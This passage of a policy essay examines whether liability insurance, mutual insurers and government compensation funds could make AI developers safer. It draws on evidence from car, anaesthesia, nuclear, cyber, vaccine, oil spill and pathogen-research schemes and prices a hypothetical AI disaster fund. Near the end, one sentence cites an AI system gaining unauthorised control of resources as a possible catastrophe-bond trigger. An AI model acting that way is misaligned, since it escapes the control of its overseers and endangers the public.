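Each approach has problems. By 1982 nearly all the no-fault states had already passed their laws, so Cummins and his colleagues had few legal changes to study and relied heavily on differences between states. Death rates also fell across the country as cars improved and police enforced drink-driving laws more strictly, and the timing varied from state to state. Most importantly, deaths are an awkward measure of these laws' effects, because a death is serious enough to permit a lawsuit in nearly every no-fault state. The laws therefore gave the least protection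 from lawsuits to the drivers who caused the worst accidents.

Cohen and Dehejia also found that insurance itself made drivers less careful. They estimated that deaths rose by about 2 per cent for each percentage point fall in the share of drivers without insurance. This is hard to believe, because an average 1 per cent of drivers accounts for 1 per cent of deaths, and these newly insured drivers would have to cause additional deaths equal to 2 per cent of the total. Uninsured drivers may well be more dangerous than average, but the estimate probably also reflects other changes that happened when states made insurance compulsory.

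Quebec offers a clearer test of the law's effect. In 1978 it abolished lawsuits over road injuries, and a public insurer began to cover injuries at flat rates. Rose Anne Devlin estimated that deaths rose by nearly 10 per cent. The same reform made insurance compulsory, so some of the increase may have come from drivers who previously could not afford to drive with cover. Even so, the results in Quebec, which combined flat pricing with the end of liability, were worse than those most researchers found in the United States.

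Trout takes the American evidence to suggest that first-party and liability insurers control moral hazard about equally well. That conclusion is too strong, because some good studies did find a difference, and the failure of others to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Drivers are also a poor model for AI developers, as Trout partly acknowledges by citing the point that drivers are unusual in being both likely injurers and likely victims. Even drivers who no longer fear a lawsuit have reason to be careful because a crash could hurt them, but an AI developer lacks that reason when its software wrecks factories far away.

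Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found more encouraging evidence for inspection in another study of drivers, whose American insurer offered possible discounts if they let it monitor their driving. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became about 30 per cent safer. Monitoring can therefore change behaviour as well as identify careful people, at least when a cheap device can measure the risky behaviour directly.

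### Anaesthesia and the insurers' files

Anaesthesia is an often-cited example of insurance improving safety. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project. Insurers let anaesthetists read closed malpractice claim files and look for patterns that no single hospital could see. Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that contributed to a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to obtain.

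In a 1990 paper, Robert Caplan and his colleagues analysed 1,541 claims and found that about a third involved a failure of breathing. Of those, 85 per cent ended in death or brain damage, and reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented 72 per cent. The two devices that mattered most were the pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and so shows when a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe.

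It is uncertain how far deaths from anaesthesia fell. The US Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that the death rate had dropped from about 1 in 5,000 in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002, after his own data and a review of other studies suggested a rate of about 1 in 13,000. Part of the disagreement is over which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic, since many patients who die in surgery were already very ill.

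The project also came too late to explain the first improvements. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985 and the national society followed in 1986, four years before the study of breathing failures appeared. Insurance still played a part at Harvard, where the hospitals jointly owned an insurer whose records showed that anaesthetists accounted for a share of payouts far out of proportion to their number.

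John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, counted serious accidents among healthy patients there. He found ten in 757,000 anaesthetics before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the second group would have had about three accidents, so the drop to one could easily have been luck.

Frederick Cheney and his colleagues analysed 6,894 of the project's claims in 2006 and found that the share involving death or brain damage had fallen steadily since 1975. The fall did not speed up when hospitals adopted the two monitors, but breathing failures became a smaller part of the worst cases, which suggests that the monitors prevented some of them. The project's files don't record how many anaesthetics went well or include injuries that never led to a claim.

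The project can probably explain some of the fall in breathing accidents, but not most of the overall fall in deaths. Better drugs, training and equipment arrived over the same years. The insurers mainly contributed information, which doctors turned into advice and standards. AI insurers could pool their files in the same way for common failures, such as wrong refunds and leaked data, but they would have no files on catastrophes.

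### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time, but the lesson from that incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

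The accident happened even though American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, already covered the plant's liability to the public, and the liability insurers' engineers were already inspecting plants. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point, although nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the pool.

The pool seems to understand its risks, though an insurer can judge a danger well without doing much to reduce it. Its staff include nuclear engineers, who inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. Their plant ratings correlate with government inspectors' findings. In a 1981 study, premiums implied that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's best-known estimate was once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers checked both figures against the accident record and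 found that the insurers' was closer.

The industry changed more after the accident. Within the year, plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads lessons from mishaps such as the one at Davis-Besse. In 1980 they founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover their own losses, at first mainly the cost of buying electricity while a plant is shut. A plant owner must belong to INPO to buy a policy from NEIL, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

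Safety appears to have improved greatly. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. But the government also rewrote its safety rules after the accident, and every operator had just seen a competitor lose a reactor. Because these changes happened together, no study can determine precisely how much of the improvement the insurers caused.

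Trout concludes that mutuals work better than insurers owned by shareholders. Nuclear plant owners needed to police each other because one company's accident had turned the public against them all. But some utilities had already owned a mutual that insured their property, Nuclear Mutual Limited, since 1973, and mutual ownership alone had not produced anything like INPO.

The kind of loss an insurer covers may matter as much as who owns the insurer. Liability insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island. Cleaning up the plant cost its owner about $1 billion, of which property insurance paid $300 million. If inspections could halve the annual chance of such an accident from 1 in 400 to 1 in 800, they would save a liability insurer an average of about $89,000 per reactor each year. An insurer that covered the whole clean-up would save $1.25 million,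 so it could afford to spend about fourteen times as much on inspections.

A scheme that covered only liability would therefore have left nuclear insurers with little reason to prevent the accident that actually happened. A liability insurer would have far more at stake with AI, because software that wrecks 10,000 factories leaves the developer's own computers intact and most of the loss falls on other people. But the insurer would care only about losses up to its policy limit, and it would ignore some of the developer's own losses, such as the income lost if customers or regulators abandoned the developer's models after a disaster. Those losses could give a mutual of AI developers an extra reason to prevent accidents, as similar losses did in the nuclear industry.

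Congress added retrospective assessments to the Price-Anderson Act in 1975, but Trout notes that effective self-regulation came only after the Three Mile Island accident, when operators also began paying premiums in advance. This is a reason to be cautious about proposals that rely on charging AI developers after a disaster, but it isn't decisive, because before the accident the charge was at most $5 million per reactor and had existed for only a few years.

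INPO also depends on the government. It works mainly through peer pressure, but in one case Trout describes, it forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Self-interest can also work against openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal embarrassing facts about both companies, and they settled after other plant owners pressed them to.

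### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest existing market to AI insurance, and critics of regulation by insurance draw much of their evidence from it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers struggle to tell which companies have good security. Premiums depend mainly on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's.

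The most damaging finding is that the way insurers respond to a cyberattack can limit what is learned from it. An insurer often sends the victim to a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. This arrangement can keep their findings secret in court, and lawyers often discourage investigators from writing a full report. The company becomes harder to sue, but it may not learn how to prevent the next attack. The insurer can also lose information it needs to price policies and advise other customers.

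Trout's replies vary in strength. He points out that insurers can require precautions even when they can't price them. Many cyber insurers, for instance, have raised the minimum standard by refusing to cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. But they imposed many such conditions only after heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers can afford to learn that way from attacks that cost a few million dollars each, but learning from a $100 billion disaster would be far more expensive.

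He also argues that crude premiums are still useful because they can discourage a risky business from expanding. He adds that a government agency would find it just as hard to judge an AI company's safety. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers an agency, but it doesn't show that insurers can judge safety well.

Cyber insurers' profits are less persuasive evidence. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32 per cent of their premiums that year. Trout infers that they had priced such attacks well. But Merck's claim, which was nearly half the total, was against its property insurers. NotPetya is therefore better evidence that losses can fall on policies that nobody had priced for them, which could also happen with AI. Profits also can't show whether insurance makes policyholders safer, because an insurer can profit from increasingly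 careless policyholders if it charges them enough.

Evidence from pollution insurance suggests that the effect of cover on safety depends on the size of the danger. Trout reports that cover for frequent, small releases sometimes made companies dirtier, or at best slightly cleaner, while cover for large spills and tank leaks reduced harm. If the pattern holds for AI, insuring developers against catastrophes could make them safer, as supporters claim, even if critics are right about insurance for everyday errors. The evidence is weak support for a forecast about AI, though, because the studies of large accidents rely heavily on data from fuel tanks.

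### What would have to be true of AI

Trout's 2025 article proposes a compulsory policy designed around these lessons. Only a few developers of the most advanced models would have to buy it, and it would cover only named catastrophes, with a limit of at least $2 billion per developer. Insurers could not exclude events such as the failure of a power grid. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive insurer, which would do little to challenge its owner's decisions.

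He expects insurers in the ordinary market to refuse. He estimates from conversations with insurers that they would charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that few would sell much more than $500 million. Governments would then encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies form a pool if the developers didn't.

Having few policyholders would help an insurer supervise them. With only five clients, it could send a team of engineers to each one, which no car insurer could do. But if five developers pay all its premiums, losing one costs it a fifth of its income, so it may hesitate to offend them. A compulsory policy from a single insurer removes that fear, because the developers can't go elsewhere. However, courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. If developers are liable only for negligence,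 a single insurer would want each of them to meet the usual standard, but might resist research that raised the standard for all of them.

The insurer would also have to keep up with the technology. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. A tank changes little between yearly inspections, but an AI insurer would have to inspect every major new model before release, and perhaps before the developer used it internally. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices partly on tests of the AI system itself, much as cyber insurers use simulated break-ins, rather than wait for claims.

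Insurers would need people who can run such tests and judge the results, and most of those people work for the developers. The nuclear industry dealt with a similar shortage by lending engineers to INPO. AI developers could lend staff to a mutual, though they would be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers see an unreleased model. Insurers don't yet seem to be looking closely even at businesses that only use AI. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

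Finally, the premium has to be large enough to matter compared with the rewards of being first. At 10 per cent of the limit, a $2 billion policy costs $200 million a year. Suppose a developer can halve its risk by spending another month on safety tests, and the insurer then halves the premium. The developer saves $100 million. If the new model would bring in $6 billion in its first year, that saving covers only about six days of lost sales, whereas a month's delay costs about $500 million, and perhaps much more if a competitor releases a similar model first.

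Full, risk-priced cover for the $100 billion factory disaster would have a much stronger effect, because halving the 1 per cent yearly risk would save the developer $500 million, about the cost of the delay. But private insurers can't sell such a policy, and a backstop with a flat fee would remove most of the saving.

With realistic policy limits, an AI insurer's power would come mainly from its right to refuse cover. If the law forbids a developer to release a model without insurance, an insurer that isn't satisfied with the safety tests can stop the release, however small its premium discounts are. The insurer would then act much like a licensing authority. If it is a mutual, the developers who own it would decide whether a competitor may sell its newest product. Because they would share the cost of a disaster, they would have good reason to block a dangerous model, but they would also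 have a commercial reason to block a safe one.

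## Schemes that pay victims and charge the risk creator

A government can pay the victims of a disaster and charge the industry behind it without insuring any company's liability. The United States has done this for vaccine injuries since 1988 and for oil spills since 1990. Victims can collect from either fund without proving that anyone was careless, and each industry has paid into its fund in advance through a tax on its product. The two schemes differ in how much the company that caused the harm still has to pay.

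### Vaccine injuries

In the 1980s, rising legal costs drove some makers of childhood vaccines out of the market, and the rest raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, an overview by the health policy research group KFF. In 1986 Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). Manufacturers pay into a trust fund through a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, which comes to 75 cents on a flu vaccine and $2.25 on the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR).

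Suppose the baker has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a flu vaccination and is still ill seven months later.

1. She files a petition with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The health department reviews her medical records and the Justice Department argues the government's side, as HRSA's *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains. (HRSA, the Health Resources and Services Administration, runs the programme.)
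2. If her reaction meets the conditions on an official table of injuries, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove otherwise. For an injury that is not on the table, she would have to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.
3. If she wins, the fund pays for her medical care, her lost income and her lawyer. It usually pays the lawyer even if she loses.

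A petitioner who is unhappy with the result, or who has waited too long for one, can sue the manufacturer instead. Hickey and Rogers (2025), in *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*, note that the law limits manufacturers' liability in such suits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the law bars claims over a vaccine's design.

The fund had spent about $5.7 billion by August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Half of the 26,670 petitions decided since 1988 succeeded, and the average award was about $378,000. Petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 led to roughly two awards per million doses. A decision takes two to three years on average. Lawyers' fees and costs have made up 11 per cent of spending since 1988 but 31 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, so a no-fault scheme does not necessarily stay cheap to run.

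The tax on a vaccine does not depend on how much harm the vaccine causes. Flu vaccines led to about 3.1 awards per million doses and the MMR vaccine to about 1.2, yet the MMR tax is three times as high. MMR awards may be larger, since a child can need care for life, but nobody designed the tax to reflect that. The tax also doesn't reward a manufacturer for making a safer flu vaccine than its competitors. In the early years it was also too high. GAO reported that by the end of fiscal year 1999 the fund had paid out nearly $350 million and still held $1.46 billion.

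### Pandemic countermeasures

A different programme covers vaccines, drugs and devices used in a public health emergency. A 2005 law lets the health secretary give their makers immunity from almost all lawsuits except those for wilful misconduct. Injured people apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which taxpayers fund. The Congressional Research Service (2021) described its compensation as generally somewhat more limited than the VICP's.

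If the baker's reaction had followed a COVID-19 vaccination, she would have had one year to apply. HRSA would have decided her claim without a court, and would not have paid her legal fees or compensated her for pain. Unless her injury was on an official table, she would have needed "compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence that the vaccine directly caused it.

By June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2 per cent, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had paid 90. Nearly three-quarters of the rejected claims failed because the applicant missed the deadline or did not supply medical records. The low success rate is therefore poor evidence of how many of the injuries were real, but it shows how much a short deadline and a demanding application can reduce what a compensation programme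 pays out.

The programme was also far too small for the emergency. It received roughly 27 times as many claims during the pandemic as in its first decade, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). GAO's *COVID-19* found that by June 2024 HRSA had decided only a quarter of the claims it had ever received. Two years later, almost half of the COVID-19 claims were still undecided. An AI fund would face the same problem if it had enough staff to handle fifty claims a year and 10,000 factories applied in a month.

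One reasonable argument for shielding the makers is that in a pandemic the government wants a new vaccine quickly, and a company that fears lawsuits may decline to produce it. But the CICP leaves injured people with less. Because the makers pay neither damages nor a tax, the scheme does not make them careful, though regulators still may.

### Oil spills

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes the party responsible for a spill pay for it unless it has one of a few defences, such as an act of war. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay when the responsible party doesn't. The fund has been financed mainly by a tax on each barrel of oil, which rose from 5 cents in 1990 to 9 cents in 2017.

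Suppose a tanker spill causes $400 million in clean-up costs and lost income, and the law limits the owner's liability to $150 million. The government can draw on the fund to start cleaning up at once. Fishermen first send their claims to the ship's owner, and can turn to the fund if the owner has not settled within 90 days. A seaside bakery can also claim the profits it lost when oil fouled the beach, even though no oil touched its premises, because the Act overrides the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses. The Coast Guard, which runs the fund, then recovers $150 million from the owner, and the fund bears the other $250 million. If the owner was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, the limit does not apply and the Coast Guard can pursue the owner for the full $400 million.

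The tax spreads the cost that the fund cannot recover, while the spiller's liability encourages care. Oil companies paid $90,000 in tax on a million barrels whether the ship was sound or rusting, but the owner of a rusting ship was more likely to face a bill of $150 million or more.

The largest test came in 2010, when the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded and more than 100 million gallons of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The Gulf's victims did well largely because BP was rich and agreed not to rely on the legal limit on its liability for damages, which was only $75 million, apart from clean-up costs. The fund can now spend up to $1.5 billion on one incident, after Congress raised the cap from $1 billion. Even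 with the higher cap, more than $64 billion of the same bill would have gone unpaid if the well's owner had had only $1 billion in assets.

The tax expired at the end of 2025. The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) told companies to leave it out of their 2026 payments unless Congress revived it. The lapse seems unlikely to increase pollution from ordinary spills, although an article on the news site Common Dreams argued that it exposes the country to more pollution. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, its interest has recently exceeded its spending, and the tax never rewarded a company for preventing a spill. The lapse could matter after a run of very large spills by companies that cannot repay the fund.

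The tax also missed some of the oil that the fund covers. In 2011 the tax authorities decided that crude from oil sands did not count as "crude oil" under the tax code, but the fund still pays when that crude spills. A tax on AI models could easily leave a similar gap if the law defined the taxed models more narrowly than the models whose harms the fund covers.

### Cyber insurance covers both sides

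A single cyber policy usually combines first-party and liability cover. If criminals lock a bakery's computers and steal its customers' card details, the policy pays to restore the computers and replace the income lost while they were down. It also pays damages if the customers sue. A backstop for cyber insurers would therefore protect the bakery both as a victim and as a business whose weak security harmed others.

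The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance* (2025) proposes such a backstop. US insurers paid about $3 billion in cyber claims in 2023, while White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. The think tank attributes much of this gap to accumulation risk, the risk of many claims at once, which arises because most businesses use the same few operating systems and cloud providers.

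The federal programme would cover only what cyber insurers already cover, and would exclude war. It might take effect when a single incident causes claims worth half the market's annual premiums. A board of experts would decide which claims belonged to the incident. This is hard because many unrelated attackers may exploit one software flaw, as they did with Log4Shell. Each insurer would pay its own claims up to a set amount, called a retention, and then a small share of the rest, perhaps 10 per cent. The government would pay the remainder and recover its money through a surcharge on cyber policies.

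Suppose the market collects $10 billion a year in premiums, so the trigger is $5 billion of claims. An insurer with a $200 million retention and $600 million of claims would pay $240 million, and the government would pay $360 million. If the government paid $4 billion across all insurers, a 5 per cent surcharge on premiums would repay it in eight years, ignoring interest.

The bakery would pay that surcharge. The company that sold it faulty software would pay nothing extra unless someone sued, and the criminals would pay nothing. The think tank expects virtually no cost to taxpayers, but that depends on businesses continuing to buy cyber insurance after its price rises. Each business that drops its policy leaves the others with more to repay.

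The proposal takes seriously the moral hazard that an insurer might accept careless customers and count on the government to pay after a large attack. The think tank replies that such an insurer would probably fail before then, because the precautions that limited the damage from the NotPetya attack, such as backups and prompt software updates, also prevent everyday ransomware losses. This is a good argument about attacks, but it is weaker for faults in the software itself. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the affected businesses were paying for better security. An insurer with a good record on everyday claims could still lose heavily from a fault of this kind, and a fault in a popular AI model would probably be similar.

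In its May 2026 comment to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies explained why simply extending TRIA to cyber losses would not work. TRIA restored cover that insurers had stopped selling, but cyber insurers still sell theirs and need help with losses that hit many policyholders at once. TRIA also pays only after an official certifies an act of terrorism, and a cyber programme should instead start when the industry's losses reach a set total, whoever caused them. Terrorism insurers face almost only rare disasters, but cyber insurers pay claims every day, so the government could require cyber insurers to share anonymised data on which precautions worked.

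In 2025 the think tank thought insurers' checks on customers were beginning to produce measurable improvements in security, but in 2026 it told the Treasury that cyber insurance was failing to improve security behaviour, partly because insurers still rely on what customers report about themselves. Even so, it advised against letting the government set minimum security standards or vary an insurer's retention with the quality of its checks, because it thought insurers learn more when they are free to make mistakes. Its programme would make cyber cover cheaper and easier to find but would not charge the makers of dangerous software.

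### Insurance for pathogen research

The pandemic schemes of 2020 had nobody to charge, because a virus that comes from an animal has no owner, but a laboratory can be charged for the risk that one of its viruses escapes. *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis*, a 2016 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, proposed charging for the risk of research that could start a pandemic. This meant experiments that make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. A laboratory could buy compulsory liability insurance, or the government could commission an estimate of the expected harm and charge for it. Either way, the cost would become part of the research budget, and a funder would support the project only if it was worth its full cost to society.

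Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. Its expected harm, and therefore its charge, is $100 million a year. If the scientists could answer the same question with a weakened strain that is a hundred times less likely to cause a pandemic, the charge would fall to $1 million, and a funder with a $5 million budget would choose the weakened strain without having to understand virology.

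The laboratory would pay far less under the insurance version of the proposal than under a government charge. No insurer could pay $10 trillion. If the laboratory bought $1 billion of cover, the pure premium for the original experiment would be only $10,000 a year, one ten-thousandth of the expected harm. The policy would also pay only if someone proved that the virus came from that laboratory, which can be difficult, as the years of argument about the origin of COVID-19 show. A government charge avoids both problems because the laboratory pays it in advance, based on the whole expected harm.

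The charge still has to be based on a believable probability. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory creating potential pandemic pathogens had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who had carried out some of the best-known experiments, put the chance millions of times lower. Depending on which estimate is used, the charge would either end the research or be too small to notice.

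### A fund for AI disasters

An AI fund could combine features of these schemes. It could pay victims without proof of fault, as the VICP does, then recover the money from the responsible developer, as the oil spill fund does. It could also charge developers in advance according to the danger they pose, as Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues proposed for laboratories and Trout proposed for training runs.

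Suppose the faulty software wrecks the 10,000 factories and, for simplicity, that the fund pays all $100 billion of their losses. The fund then takes over their claims against the developer. The developer is strictly liable to the fund, so the fund doesn't have to show that it was careless. The fund recovers all of the developer's $20 billion in assets, which leaves a net loss of $80 billion. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the right charge for this developer is $800 million a year.

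The safety programme described earlier costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. It reduces the developer's expected loss of its own assets by $100 million a year. If the charge reflected the whole fall in risk, it would drop by another $400 million a year. The programme pays for itself if the charge drops by at least half that amount. Under a liability policy with a $1 billion retention, the premium would have to reflect about 60 per cent of the fall in the insurer's risk, so the fund's power to recover from the developer lets it price risk somewhat less accurately. The charge still has to vary with risk, because under a flat charge the developer would save only $100 million and skip the programme.

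The factories pay nothing for this protection, so they have little reason to keep spare machines or manual controls. The fund could refuse to pay for damage that a listed precaution would have prevented. It would also need a rule for factories that already have insurance. If the fund deducted insurance payouts from its awards, as the 2001 compensation fund did, factories would gain less from buying insurance. If it repaid their insurers, factory premiums could fall and developers would bear the cost.

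| Scheme | Whose care could weaken? | Who finally pays? | Does the risk creator's cost depend on its danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICP | Vaccine makers | Makers and buyers of vaccines, through the tax | Hardly: the tax is flat and few lawsuits remain |
| CICP | Makers of emergency vaccines and drugs | Taxpayers, and victims whose claims fail | No, except after wilful misconduct |
| Oil spill fund | Companies whose spills could exceed their limit | The spiller up to its limit, then the oil industry and its customers | Yes, up to the limit |
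| Proposed cyber reinsurance | Cyber insurers and their customers | Buyers of cyber insurance, through surcharges | Only if someone sues a software maker |
| Pathogen research charge | Laboratories, if the charge is too low | Research funders | Yes, if the estimates are good |
| AI fund | Factories, and developers if charges are flat | The responsible developer, then other developers and their customers | Yes, through recovery and risk-priced charges |

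### Which losses did AI cause?

The fund has to decide that AI caused a loss before it pays. A table like the VICP's could help. For example, if officials announced that a model version had failed between two dates, the fund would presume that the failure caused any breakdown of a machine running that version during that period.

Some machines would have broken down anyway, but too few to matter much in the factory example. If 100 of the 10,000 factories have a breakdown in an ordinary year, about six would have one in any three weeks. At $10 million each, the fund would wrongly pay about $60 million out of $100 billion. The presumption would work much less well for losses with many possible causes, such as a bakery's falling sales or a clerk's lost job. The fund could exclude such losses or require proof of the cause.

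In the early 2000s the vaccine programme also received several thousand petitions claiming, contrary to the official view of causation, that vaccines had caused autism. Its judges heard a few test cases and rejected them in 2009 and 2010, and the programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions over the next two fiscal years. The test cases saved the judges from hearing the same evidence thousands of times, but the families waited most of a decade for an answer.

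In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Daniel Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and the law professor Gabriel Weil discuss the same problem for catastrophe bonds. They compare three triggers: a court judgment, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of resources, and a total of AI-related losses across the industry. A judgment is accurate but slow, while a measurable event is quick but may not match the harm. They suggest setting the money aside when the event happens and releasing it after a court confirms liability. That suits investors, who don't want to pay for somebody else's accident, but it makes victims wait. The fund can instead pay victims on the official announcement and dispute liability with the developer afterwards. If a foreign saboteur was to blame, the fund bears the loss and the factories keep their payouts.

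### Who would set the charges?

The long-running American funds use flat charges because counting doses and barrels is much easier than judging safety. When Michigan's fuel tank fund used a flat charge, owners kept leaking tanks in the ground. Private insurers later gave them a reason to replace those tanks. An AI fund with a flat charge could also give developers too little reason to reduce risk, and the losses could be much larger.

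Reti and Weil want independent evaluators to score each developer's safety practices in a "Catastrophic Risk Index". Developers would sell catastrophe bonds, and those with worse scores would pay investors more. The bond prices might help an AI fund set its charges, because investors would be risking their own money and the fund's officials would not.

Those prices would still reflect investors' fear as well as the danger itself. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2 per cent of their money each year and want an extra payment of four to six times that amount, for a total of 10 to 14 per cent. Two developers with the same risk could therefore pay 10 and 14 per cent because investors find one harder to understand. The bonds would also be small at first. Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.5 per cent of the factory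 loss. Reti and Weil think regulation and experience could raise this to $3 billion to $5 billion.

A sensible fund would probably begin with a few broad risk categories, based on checks that are hard to fake, and let outside evaluators argue for changes. Charges based on these categories may reflect only a quarter of the real difference in risk. In that case, the programme would save the developer $200 million, which is still less than it costs. Until the charges reflected risk more accurately, the fund would have to make the programme a condition of membership, and the government would have to stop developers from operating outside the fund.

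### Trading the fund for immunity

Developers would have a strong reason to ask for immunity in return for paying into a fund. Vaccine makers got broad immunity in 1986, and makers of emergency countermeasures got nearly complete immunity in 2005. Congress limited the airlines' liability within days of the September 11 attacks.

The bargain made more sense for vaccines because manufacturers were leaving the market, a properly made vaccine still injures a few people, and people who refuse it can infect others. AI developers have kept releasing models with very little insurance, so it is harder to argue that the public must offer them immunity to get the product.

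Immunity would also make the fund depend entirely on accurate pricing. If the developer's $20 billion were safe, the fund would have to charge for the whole $100 billion. The safety programme would save the developer nothing under a flat charge, and the developer would run it only if the charge reflected at least 60 per cent of the resulting fall in risk.

The oil spill law offers a better compromise. Developers could have a high limit on what they owe the fund, and lose that limit if they hid test results or broke a safety rule. A limit of $15 billion would give a developer with $20 billion a chance of surviving an honest mistake. The legislature would have to set the limit before any disaster, though a later legislature could still lower it. The law would also need to preserve the fund's claim if the developer settled privately with its largest customers.

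### Losses larger than the fund

Suppose five developers each pay $800 million a year and the disaster happens after five years. The fund has collected $20 billion and recovers another $20 billion from the responsible developer, so it has to borrow $60 billion from the government. The four surviving developers together pay $3.2 billion a year, so repaying the loan would take almost 19 years, even without interest. During that time the fund would have nothing for another disaster. The survivors might also go bankrupt or move abroad, and taxpayers would then bear much of the loss.

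The fund could limit each victim's payment, as workers' compensation does, and pay households and small businesses before large companies with their own insurance. That would let the fund help more victims, but no payment scheme could deal with a disaster that killed a large part of the population or destroyed the government that promised the loan.

A charge can still take such a disaster into account, because the amount a developer pays beforehand does not have to equal what the fund could pay out afterwards. If a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the government could charge that sum even though nobody could pay the $10 trillion. The developer would then have a reason to make the run safer or abandon it. The government could spend the money on prevention, since saving it for compensation would be pointless.

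Weil has suggested doing something similar through the courts. As Trout describes the idea, a developer that caused a smaller harm would pay punitive damages if the harm was a sign of a much larger, uninsurable risk. If an AI system did $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe, the court could add $100 million. Trout objects that this would be a new and possibly unconstitutional use of punitive damages, that warning incidents may be hard to find, and that judges and juries would guess the probabilities inconsistently. He also thinks a developer might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safety research. These objections are serious, but a charge set in advance depends on the same doubtful probabilities, and after a real incident the people estimating them at least have some evidence to examine.
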